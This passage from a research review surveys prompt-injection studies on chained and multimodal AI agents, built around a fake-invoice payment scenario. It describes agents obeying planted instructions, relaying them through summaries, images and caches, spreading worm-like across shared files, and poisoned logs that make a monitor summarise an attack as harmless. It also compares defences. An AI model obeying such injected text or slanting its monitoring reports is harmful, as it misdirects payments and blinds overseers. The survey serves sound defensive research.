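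Where an instruction appears may matter as much as whether the agent is reading or writing. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction in a project's documentation 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. GPT-4o was most easily misled by web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most easily misled by shared documents and calendar entries. A relay moves an instruction from a document to a note and often to another model, and either change can affect the chance that an agent obeys it.

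### What three runs can show

Each mixed pair in Wang's study rests on three runs. The 95% confidence intervals in the paper come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96. For two successes in three runs, the interval is 21% to 94%. The same share in 30 runs would give 49% to 81%. For Haiku as the writer in a mixed pair, zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 56%. The evidence that Haiku writes clean summaries comes mainly from the 20 runs with web pages and the six PDF runs with Haiku in both roles.

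Some differences between models may also be accidental, because the samples are small. GPT-4o-mini never put the canary in a report after reading its own summary of a visible injection, but did so three times out of three after reading DeepSeek's. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copies the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrases it and makes it too vague to follow. This is plausible, but the same paraphrases would have to be clear enough for two other models, since GPT-4o-mini's summaries worked three times out of three on DeepSeek and twice on Haiku.

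Wang ran the experiments in March 2026 with models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models have replaced them, and the differences between Gemini versions showed that one generation's vulnerability is a poor predictor of the next's. The trials used undisguised instructions, which may be easier to recognise than an attack that looks like part of the document.

Other studies provide little evidence about systems that mix model families. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a financial system of six agents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, but ran it on only one model at a time. For each attack, it reports the highest success rate among the three models, so each figure describes the most vulnerable model rather than a typical one.

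### When the canary disappears but the instruction survives

The canary test can miss attacks as well as overcount them. Suppose agent A writes that the supplier has changed its bank and gives the attacker's account number, but leaves out the meaningless canary string. The payment agent could then pay the attacker, while the log would show that agent A had removed the injection.

Wang describes Claude's summaries as accurate and free of the attack, but the stage counts show only that they lacked the canary. It is unknown how often a summary without the canary still carried a paraphrase of the attack. To work, a paraphrase of this attack would have had to keep at least the address to which the agent should send its report.

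*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether attackers could plant text in security logs to make a language model summarise an attack as harmless. With only simple defences, the summary never contained the explicit label the attackers wanted, but in 96% of cases it left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. A monitor that searched for the label would have missed nearly all of these successful injections.

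A test can score the meaning of the saved text instead. Leong counted a rule as stored if the saved text named the attacker's address, however the agent had worded it. *MemSecBench* (2026) compares memory before and after the agent writes to it, and checks whether the new or changed entries together express what the attacker wanted. A successful call to the memory tool does not count as proof. Scoring by meaning can recognise a paraphrase, but somebody has to judge what the entries mean, whereas anyone can verify a canary by searching for it.

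A study of relays could use both methods together, with the canary showing that words from the document reached a certain point and a judgement of meaning showing whether the attacker's purpose reached it too.

### Turning a picture into text on the way

In all of Wang's PDF trials, agent A received text that the software had already extracted, not an image of the page. The trials therefore don't show what happens to a sentence inside the invoice's logo.

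Some systems transcribe images for other models. *SeeingEye* (2025) pairs a small multimodal model with a text-only reasoning model. The developers instruct the first model to describe what is visible and to copy any text on the screen word for word. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that many document systems also fall back on OCR when extraction from the PDF is not enough.

Agent A could make the attack more dangerous just by faithfully copying the sentence in the logo, because agent B would then receive it as text. That could undo the safety advantage of images, as OCR transcripts largely did for Qwen3-VL-8B.

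Let v be the share of cases in which an agent obeys the command when it receives the page image itself. Let c be the share in which agent A copies the command, and t the share in which agent B obeys the copy. The relay is more dangerous than giving agent B the image if:

c × t > v

Liu and colleagues tested models singly and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out 91% of the append commands in images, while GPT-5-nano followed 82% of the commands as text but none as images. If Gemini transcribed the page for GPT-5-nano, these figures suggest that the command would succeed in roughly 75% of cases (0.91 × 0.82).

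This chain is hypothetical, and the 75% is an inference from separate experiments. The estimate assumes that Gemini would copy the command as accurately in an ordinary transcription as when asked for that passage alone, and that GPT-5-nano would treat the transcript like the original text. Errors in the transcript would probably lower the figure, while presenting the transcript as a colleague's note might raise it.

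Whether the attack succeeds depends heavily on the second model. Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed the same type of command in only 2% of cases when it was given as text, so even a perfect transcript would rarely succeed against it. The first agent's task also matters, because an agent that writes a summary may drop the sentence in the logo, as Claude did in Wang's trials, while one that must copy every word has no reason to omit it.

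#### The nearest direct test

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing such a chain. Its agent used GPT-4o to browse shopping sites, classified advertisements and a discussion forum. In some versions, another model first captioned the pictures on each page, and GPT-4o received the captions as text alongside a screenshot.

The attacker could add an adversarial perturbation to a single image, such as a product photo, to try to make the agent believe something false about the product or take a particular action, such as adding it to the basket.

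| What GPT-4o received | How the attacker prepared the picture | Captions with the attacker's content | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | On several versions of CLIP | – | 10% |
| Screenshot and its own captions | On several versions of CLIP | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot and captions by an open model | On that open model | 92% | 31% |

When the attacker instead wrote openly in the page's text, the attack succeeded in 40% of cases. A picture was therefore almost as effective as text when the attacker had the captioning model's weights. The open captioning model had turned a perturbation that might not have affected GPT-4o into a sentence in GPT-4o's input.

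The rise from 10% to 31% exaggerates the effect of captions, because the attacker also used a better method in the second case. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, since the attack method was the same and GPT-4o handled every step. In those rows, adding captions still nearly doubled the success rate.

Being text may not be the only reason the captions were dangerous. The altered picture took up less than 5% of the pixels in a screenshot, but GPT-4o received it much larger when writing a caption, and Wu and colleagues found that a larger picture makes this kind of attack more effective. The test also used no legible lettering, and some of the attacks aimed to create false beliefs instead of giving commands.

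*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes an attack more like the sentence in the logo. The attacker places an instruction in something visible on the screen of the first agent in a group, and adjusts its size and position to attract that agent's attention. To isolate the effect of transcription, an experiment would have to give the same second agent the same instruction twice, once as a page image and once as another agent's transcript.

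Copying an instruction also does not guarantee that the next agent will obey it. In the chain with the open captioning model, 92% of captions carried the attacker's content, but only 31% of attacks succeeded. GPT-4o did not do what the attacker wanted in about two thirds of the cases where the content reached it.

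## What decides whether an instruction survives several hand-offs?

A company with many invoices might use four agents to process each one. The first reads the invoice, the second enters it in the accounts, the third checks the budget and the fourth pays. To reach the fourth agent, a sentence planted in the invoice has to survive several hand-offs, or hops. Whether it does depends partly on what the agents pass on. They can rewrite the material in their own words, forward the original file or, in some experimental systems, pass on the internal state of the model that read it.

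### The same chance at every hop

If every hop passes an instruction on with the same probability p, the share of instructions that survive n hops is:

S( n ) = pⁿ

With p = 0.73, 73% survive one hop, 53% survive two and 39% survive three. Half have disappeared after:

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.73 ≈ 2.2 hops

The 0.73 comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studied personal assistants that never contact each other. Their users exchange ordinary files, so one person's assistant may read a report and later write a handover note that a colleague's assistant reads. To spread, a planted instruction has to enter the first assistant's memory, reappear in a file it writes for another purpose, and then enter the next assistant's memory. The researchers simulated this in 30 small groups of people, with two runs per group. All the assistants ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all the files were plain text.

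The rate of 0.73 covers only the runs in which the instruction had already entered at least one assistant's memory, which happened 38% of the time. An attacker's chance of reaching hop n is therefore:

0.38 × 0.73ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 28% for the second hop and 20% for the third. In the simulation, 30% of runs reached the second hop and 12% reached the third. About half of the chains stopped only because the simulation ran out of assistants, and correcting for this raises the figures to 35% and 18%. With or without this correction, the instruction got from the first hop to the second more easily than from the second to the third, so a constant rate is only a rough description.

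The researchers also measured the longest chain in each run. Assistants can write several files, and each file can have several readers, so a run counts as reaching the third hop if the instruction gets there by any path. An invoice system in which each agent writes one note for the next has only one path and would probably lose instructions faster. The counts for individual files support this. Assistants that had the instruction in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop, and out of about 65% at the second and third.

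### What rewriting removes

Most of this loss came from omission rather than paraphrase. Of the files that still carried the planted message, 72% to 80% contained a word-for-word copy of the instruction to pass it on.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash handover briefs, each with 12 facts such as names, deadlines and budgets, and told it to reissue the full brief at each of six hops. The final messages preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format he tested. At a survival rate of 0.73 per hop, only 15% would have remained. The same model can evidently carry details through a long chain when told to copy them, yet it often drops a planted instruction when it is writing about something else.

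A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preserved only 61% to 82% of the facts. Between the first hop and the sixth, that share fell by 22 percentage points with free prose but by only 5 with a form with fixed headings.

To test whether rewriting corrects errors, Zeng also replaced a person's name with a false one after the third hop. The false name remained after the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and true names survived about as often. The test used only the small model and chains where the original name had lasted until the third hop. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the false name, so no model could have corrected it from the message alone. Whether a stronger model would correct a name that conflicted with other facts remains untested. In an invoice system, a tidy form could preserve the attacker's account number as reliably as the supplier's.

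### Forwarding something unchanged

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared rewritten messages with material that agents forward unchanged. Their test agents ran on OpenClaw and communicated through shared chat channels. An agent that had accepted the instruction passed it on by writing it out in a message, sharing a link to a web page, or recommending an add-on package that contained it. The researchers ran 30 chains of up to five hops for each method. After a successful hop, the next one succeeded 74% of the time with messages, 86% with links and 96% with packages.

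The messages weakened as successive agents rewrote them. An order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the requested changes became vaguer. But a link or package leads to the same text no matter how many agents pass it on.

In the study's tests of a single infection on the same model, messages succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 91% for packages and 66% for links. They fell behind over several hand-offs, which suggests that repeated rewriting caused the losses, though the two tests may not have counted success in the same way.

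The rates for *AgentWorm* also seem to leave out the first hop. Message chains averaged 3.0 hops, but the average would have been about 2.2 if the first hop had also succeeded only 74% of the time.

In the main experiment of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the assistants sent new files to a server controlled by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text. An assistant counted as infected once its memory held the attacker's aim. In the test without a server, its memory also had to hold the instruction to spread that aim. The next table applies the formula to all these rates, which apply only after a first infection has happened.

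| What the agents passed on | Model | Chance per hop | Left after five more hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten files | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 21% |
| Files with a restored instruction | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.71 | 18% |
| Files with a restored instruction | Kimi-K2.6 | 0.84 | 42% |
| Files with a restored instruction | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.93 | 70% |
| Files with a restored instruction | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.98 | 90% |
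| Rewritten messages | Minimax-M2.5 | 0.74 | 22% |
| Links | Minimax-M2.5 | 0.86 | 47% |
| Add-on packages | Minimax-M2.5 | 0.96 | 82% |

A fresh copy did not guarantee that the instruction would survive, because each assistant still had to remember it and use the server. Infected assistants kept the planted text in memory for as long as the researchers followed them, up to 15 time steps. The models differed mainly in how often they put the text into new files. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often as the other two.

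The researchers also needed far more trial runs to find wording that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna (4,002) than on GPT-OSS-120B (109). They stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so that model's result is weak evidence about how resistant it is. They did not try the strongest models available.

Whether an instruction survives also depends on how harmful it is. Most of the planted aims were harmless, such as a preference for a brand of soft drink. When the researchers used only harmful ones, such as weakening a security control or falsifying a financial record, the share of runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% on GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An order to change a supplier's bank account has a harmful aim, so the higher rates probably overstate how often it would survive.

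### Agents that have their own evidence

An agent may also give less weight to what it receives from earlier agents if it has other information. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, built chains of three agents from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 32 cases from 2025, they asked each agent whether voters should remove a Taiwanese official from office. All the agents had the same background material from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. Only the first agent also saw ten social media comments, most of which favoured removal. Each agent then passed its verdict and reasons to the next.

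On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171 on average, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. More than half of the effect was gone after two hand-offs. When an agent inherited a verdict that differed from the one it reached on the background material alone, it changed the verdict 42% of the time. On average, it moved the verdict about a quarter of the way towards its own, and it made larger corrections when the disagreement was larger.

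The written reasons carried most of the influence. When agents forwarded only the verdict and a confidence score, the average shift in the later agents fell from 0.097 to 0.021. But only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, so a search for planted words, such as a canary, would have missed nearly all of this influence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the most of the three models, by 0.28, although it had left the canary out of every summary in the two-agent tests. Evidently, a model that ignores planted commands can still be influenced by slanted opinions.

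Hsu and colleagues measured opinions, which can weaken gradually, while an agent either makes a payment or does not. Their result still suggests that a chain might correct itself if, for example, a payment agent can compare the note it receives with the supplier's registered account number. An agent whose only source is the note has no independent basis for correcting it.

### One strict agent in a mixed chain

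The agents in a real system may run on different models and do different jobs, so each has its own rate:

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose that three of the four agents in the invoice system each pass the instruction on 95% of the time or, in the last agent's case, obey it at that rate. The other is a strict summariser that passes it on 5% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4% of cases, compared with 81% if all four agents had a rate of 95%. Using the average rate of 72.5% for all four agents would wrongly predict success in 28% of cases. If the strict agent never passes the instruction on, the attack fails whatever the other agents do.

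The strict agent's position doesn't change the final product, but it does affect which agents receive the instruction. Agents before the strict one may still act on it.

Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the hops are independent, meaning that an agent's chance of passing the instruction on does not depend on how it got there. Three things can break this assumption:

- **Wear.** If each rewriting weakens the wording, later agents pass it on less often and the product is too high. The *AgentWorm* messages and the rising rate of omission on DeepSeek-V4-Flash both fit this pattern.
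- **Selection.** Suppose half of all planted instructions get past every agent and the other half get past none. The first hop then has a rate of 50%, and the formula predicts that 25% survive two hops, but in fact 50% survive any number. This is more likely when all the agents run on one model and share its weaknesses.
- **A second route.** If the payment agent can also open the original invoice, the strict summariser no longer stands in the way. With a 4% chance through the summary and an independent 50% chance through the invoice, the attack succeeds in 1 − 0.96 × 0.5, or 52% of cases.

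Shared files often give an instruction a second route. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested groups of 30 assistants, a single file in one run kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of that run's 30 infections. If an assistant ignores an instruction, the file is still there, and the next reader may follow it.

### Handing on the picture itself

In a single chain, the attack eventually dies out if each hand-off succeeds less than 100% of the time. In a large group, an instruction can keep spreading if each agent that carries it passes it to more than one other agent before losing it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a malicious image. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used small open models from 2023.

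Each simulated agent had a short chat history and an album of pictures. In every round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked the other a question about it. The other agent answered and saved the picture. The attacker's picture contained an adversarial perturbation that made agents choose it and produce a harmful sentence. Gu and colleagues call this a jailbreak, although a third party plants the picture, as in a prompt injection.

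Let c be the share of agents that have the picture, β the chance that an agent asking a question passes it to a partner without it, and γ the chance that an agent loses it in a given round. Albums have limited space, so newer pictures eventually push it out. The share then changes as follows:

dc/dt = βc( 1 − c ) / 2 − γc

The first term is divided by 2 because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, and otherwise it falls to zero. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, 75% of agents would end up carrying the picture, while none would if γ rose to 0.4.

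In their largest simulation, Gu and colleagues reported that nearly all of one million agents produced the harmful output within about 31 rounds. To save computing time, they started with the picture in 1,024 albums instead of one. According to their model, starting from a single agent would add about 14 rounds even if every attempt to pass the picture on succeeded, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the population.

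The picture could spread this way because agents stored it unchanged and the attacker had built it for their model. In nearly all the simulations, every agent ran on the same model, usually LLaVA-1.5. In one test, half of the 256 agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP. The picture still reached almost all of them, but the researchers had computed it using both models. The agents therefore do not all have to run on the same model, but the attacker needs a picture that works on every model in the group. Perturbations rarely worked on the commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested, so a group built on several of those would be a much harder target.

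Harmful instructions written into a picture as legible text infected no agents. Current models read text in pictures far better than LLaVA-1.5 did, so this result may not hold for them.

In some runs with smaller pixel changes, agents kept passing the picture on but no longer produced the exact harmful sentence. Sometimes they produced something similar, which the strict scoring did not count.

### Handing on a model's internal state

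Agents can avoid both rewriting and rereading text if one gives the other its key-value cache. As a model reads, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every layer, and it uses these through attention when processing later tokens. With this cache, the second model can start answering without processing the text again, which saves time and money. If the two models are different, they need a converter, a separate program that translates one model's cache into the other's format.

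This can bypass a defence that depends on the model reading the text. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted data. They planted a harmless command in 208 tasks, telling the model to print a fixed word, and used eight variants of the attack. The defended model obeyed 0.4% of the time when it read the material itself.

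A smaller Llama model without this defence then read the material and handed its cache to the defended model. The defended model never processed the untrusted text, but it obeyed the injected instruction in up to 44.2% of cases, depending on the converter. The rate was between 26% and 30% with the four converters trained on ordinary web text. It was only 1.9% with one other converter, but the model often refused the user's whole request in that setup, so the low figure does not indicate resistance to the injection.

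In a control test, an undefended model of the same size and design read the material, and the defended model used its cache without any conversion. The defended model still obeyed in 31.9% of cases, which shows that translation errors were not the main cause. The protection evidently depended largely on how the defended model reads untrusted text, so it disappeared when another model did the reading. In the invoice system, a strict agent's rate of 0.4% could no longer be multiplied with the other agents' rates if a cheaper agent read the invoice and handed over its cache.

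The injection test covered a single hand-off. Baser and colleagues converted caches back and forth up to six times, but they tested users' harmful requests instead of planted instructions. This raised the success rate in 16 of 24 combinations of models and converters. They also tried conversions between the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, again only with jailbreaks. Zeng points out that this kind of exchange requires access to every model's internals. Systems built from several companies' products do not normally provide that access and mostly pass text instead.

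### Mixed families and images

Only some of these studies mixed model families, and only one used images.

| Study | What the agents passed on | Models in a chain or group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Files | One model at a time | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Messages, links and packages | One model | No |
| Zeng | Complete briefs | One model at a time | No |
| Hsu and colleagues | Verdicts and reasons | GPT, Claude and Gemini, mixed in six of nine arrangements | No |
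| Gu and colleagues | A picture | Usually one model, with one test of two | Yes |
| Baser and colleagues | A cache | Two Llama-based models for injections | No |

The best evidence on mixing families comes from the study of opinions. Agents that inherited a verdict they would not have reached themselves adopted it 53% of the time when it came from a different model, and 76% when it came from the same one. But mixing models did not clearly reduce the shift across the whole chain. Later agents shifted by an average of 0.079 in mixed chains and 0.116 in chains built on one model, a difference that could be due to chance. The order of the three models also made no detectable difference.

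## Which defences reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Mixing model families does not reliably stop a planted instruction, so developers need other defences. Software can change the form in which untrusted material reaches the model, process an image before the model reads it, intervene in the model's computation, or limit what the model can do afterwards. Each defence covers only some routes, so one that stops an instruction written in white in an invoice's text layer may not stop an instruction in the invoice's logo.

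### Turning text into a picture

Zhang and colleagues used the modality gap to build a defence called Pictionary. Before the model receives a document or a tool result, the software renders the text as a black-on-white image and sends only the image. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions remain text. Pictionary doesn't remove or reword anything, but models are less likely to obey a planted instruction when it arrives as an image, probably because their training consists mostly of typed requests. Software usually cannot identify which tool results an attacker might have written, so Pictionary converts all of them.

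The researchers tested ten models on two sets of tasks. In DirectInject, a user asks questions about a document that also contains an instruction to call an unrelated tool, and any call to that tool counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo is a public test of agents that use banking, office, travel and chat tools. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds if at least one of seven fixed wordings achieves its exact goal, such as a transfer to the right account. Each cell shows the attack success rate with text, then with pictures.

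| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% |
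| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% |

Pictures never made an attack more successful. But Qwen, Grok and the two Gemini models, which were among the easiest to attack with text, remained easy to attack with pictures. Miscopied account numbers explain little of the improvement on AgentDojo, because also counting harmful tool calls with wrong details raised the attack success rates for pictures by at most 6.2 percentage points.

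#### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing fixed wordings gives little information about an attacker who can keep trying, so Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of search. One program learned to write short endings for an injection. Another used a language model to rewrite whole injections based on the target's responses. Seven experienced human testers spent 144 hours on the task, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, as text or as a picture.

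The researchers pooled the attacks from all three searches and tried them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted a task as compromised if any attack succeeded.

| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

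Pictionary helped Claude Haiku 4.5 greatly but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hardly at all. The percentages for the Claude and GPT models correspond to 42 tasks, so the drops for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are one task each and could easily be chance. These two models were already hard to attack with text, and there is no good evidence that pictures protect them further against a determined attacker.

The drop from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 applies to an agent told that it had enough information to act without asking. The researchers gave it this instruction because, with AgentDojo's default instructions, it often asked for clarification before making a vaguely specified payment, and no attack succeeded.

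Optimising injections as pictures rather than as text helped the attacker in some tests but not in others. On DirectInject, the first program's endings worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 56% of cases when optimised as pictures, but in only 14% when optimised as text and then drawn as pictures. On AgentDojo, the second program's attacks on GPT-5.4 mini worked in 4% of cases when optimised as pictures and in 21% when optimised as text and then drawn as pictures.

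On DirectInject, with three attack wordings and three models, Pictionary also did better than three defences that filter text. With Pictionary, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time and the models answered at least 99% of the users' questions correctly. With DataFilter, which rewrites a document to remove injections, attacks succeeded 13% to 32% of the time and the models answered 87% to 88% of the questions correctly. With DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, attacks succeeded 59% to 70% of the time. PromptLocate, which deletes suspicious passages, had almost no effect. The attacks were not tailored to each defence, so the ranking might change if they were.

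#### What the pictures cost

Drawing text as pictures causes the most trouble when a task requires exact copying. Zhang and colleagues tested three models, without any attack, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65 tasks with either text or pictures. When pictures replaced text, GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66 solved tasks to 56, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66 to 57.

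Differences of nine or ten tasks could partly be chance, but the agents' editing errors suggest that using pictures does reduce accuracy. To change a line of code, the agent first had to quote the existing line exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 misquoted the line, causing the edit to fail, in 0.8% of edits with text and 37.4% with pictures. It could retry failed edits, which explains why far fewer tasks failed than edits. On customer-service tasks, which need less exact copying, the three models lost only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

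Using pictures instead of text also raised the price of a task by 26% to 55%, depending on the model and the type of work. Long documents need several page-sized pictures, because a single tall one may be unreadable or exceed the provider's size limit. In a test with long tool results, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% of tasks when the results were given as text, 14% when each was a single picture and 99% when they were split into separate page pictures.

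Pictionary gives no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a scan, a screenshot or the logo on an invoice. It also renders as an image whatever text the software extracts, so a white sentence in a PDF would become legible black text, though the model is less likely to obey it in that form.

### Processing an image before the model reads it

If an image contains an injected instruction, software can transcribe the image, blur it or warn the model about it. Chen and colleagues tested seven such defences against Repeat-After-Me, their attack that gives a model the opening of the answer the attacker wants. They used the images from their 100 tool-call tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the model made the exact call.

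In the three OCR defences, GPT-5-mini transcribed the image, and the target model received the transcript together with the original image.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
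| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR, with a warning before and after | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. An instruction to use tools only at the user's request worked well on Claude but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. Blurring worked best on GPT-5.5, where earlier tests had shown that the attack needed large, clear lettering to succeed. The attack also needed clear lettering on Claude, but the same blurring left its success rate there at 25%.

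The warnings seem to have mattered more than removing the injection from the transcript. A model given a clean transcript without a warning could still read the attacker's line in the image. A full transcript surrounded by warnings was more effective on all three models, even though it could contain a second copy of the attack.

Chen and colleagues optimised the images against models without these defences and did not repeat the search with the defences in place. The table therefore shows whether existing attacks still work against a new defence, and an attacker who knew about the defence could probably do better. The comparison also measures only attack success, not how much the blurring or the warnings would harm ordinary answers.

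#### Why both directions can help

Pictionary reduces attacks by turning text into pictures, so the model sees only a picture. The OCR defences also reduce attacks, but they keep the picture and add a transcript with a warning or with the injection removed. These findings do not conflict, because Chen and colleagues never compared the same instruction as an image and as text, so their results do not suggest that text is safer.

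Replacing an image with a transcript can increase the risk. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed planted commands far more often from OCR transcripts than from page images, although its general instructions described the document as untrusted. A warning directly around the transcript may work better than a general one, but nobody has compared the two on the same model and attack. On present evidence, sending a bare transcript in place of the image is the riskiest choice. Developers could instead render text as an image, or send an existing image along with a transcript that carries a warning.

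### Removing image vectors inside the model

Blurring and OCR operate on the image itself. Gradient token masking, proposed in *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), instead removes some of the vectors that the vision encoder produces from the image. It targets adversarial perturbations.

The researchers first took a perturbed image that controlled Qwen2-VL and set short runs of the image's vectors to zero, one run at a time. Zeroing most runs made no difference, but the attack failed when they zeroed certain narrow ones. The attack therefore depended on a few vectors, even though the perturbation covered the whole image.

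To find these vectors quickly, the method calculates a score for each one:

sⱼ = ‖ ∇ⱼ ‖h‖ ‖

Here h is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to the jth image vector. A high score means a small change to that vector would greatly change the length of h. The software sets the highest-scoring 5% of vectors to zero before the model answers.

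A simpler score would use the probability of the first token instead of the hidden state h. That fails if the attacker's answer and the normal answer begin with the same word, such as "I", because the first token then provides little information about the attack. In such cases, attacks succeeded 31% of the time with the simpler score and 25% with the hidden state. When the first words differed, the rate was about 1% with either method. An attacker could exploit this by choosing an answer that begins with the same word as the normal one.

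The main tests used images perturbed for five purposes, including making the model disclose private information and making it refuse to answer. Masking cut the attacks' average success rate from 91% to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 99% to 1.6% on Phi-3-vision and from almost 100% to 1.3% on LLaVA-1.5. Small patches that moved around the image were harder to stop, and in one test masking cut their success rate only from 48% to 14%.

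The defence slowed answers only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. Memory use rose by about 8%, and scores on ordinary questions about images hardly changed. DiffPure, which cleans images with an image generator, stopped the same five kinds of attack completely. However, it took 7.22 seconds per answer and distorted images containing text, which would be a serious drawback for reading invoices.

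Gradient token masking requires the model's weights and access to its internal computation, so someone running an open model could use it, but a customer paying for access to GPT, Claude or Gemini could not. The researchers leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. They also did not test it against legible text, where it may do little. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a written command spread into the vectors for the rest of the page, so the command could still work after a few vectors were removed.

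### Limiting what an injection can do

Designers can also assume that some injections will succeed, and limit the harm they cause. One way is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its job requires. For example, a company can deny payment access to the agent that summarises invoices and email access to the agent that makes payments.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined what happens when an agent creates helpers, called subagents. In OpenClaw, a new subagent could by default use almost every tool, including one that runs commands on the computer. It also received a copy of its parent's memory and chat history, including any injection they contained, whereas a summary might have left the injection out. If someone later removed the injection from the parent's memory, existing subagents kept their copy.

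Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes a subagent's permissions when a parent agent creates it. The permissions depend on the subagent's role, and a parent cannot grant access it lacks. The subagent would receive only the parts of the parent's memory that suit its role, and would check a shared log for information that the parent has since withdrawn. Filtering memory by role works only if the software labels each part correctly when storing it.

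Least privilege cannot prevent misuse of a tool that the job requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system may send email, an injection can still make it send out private data in a plausible message. Likewise, the payment agent must be able to pay someone, and an injection could misuse that ability.

The software can ask the user to confirm such actions, a step missing from the setup in which Trail of Bits extracted a user's calendar. But Cai and colleagues caution that confirmation shifts responsibility to users, who may know little about security and cannot check every intermediate step. An office worker may approve a payment without knowing that a well-formed account number is wrong. It would help more if the software compared the number in the tool call with the supplier's registered account and showed any difference.

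### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025 for single agents, splits the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how it works. For the invoice, the steps would be:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, finds the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
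2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. The software runs the program. It records where each value came from and can check rules before every tool call.

If the invoice contains an instruction to email a stranger, the assistant doesn't send the email, because the program has no step for it. An injection can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. This protection does not depend on the second model recognising an attack.

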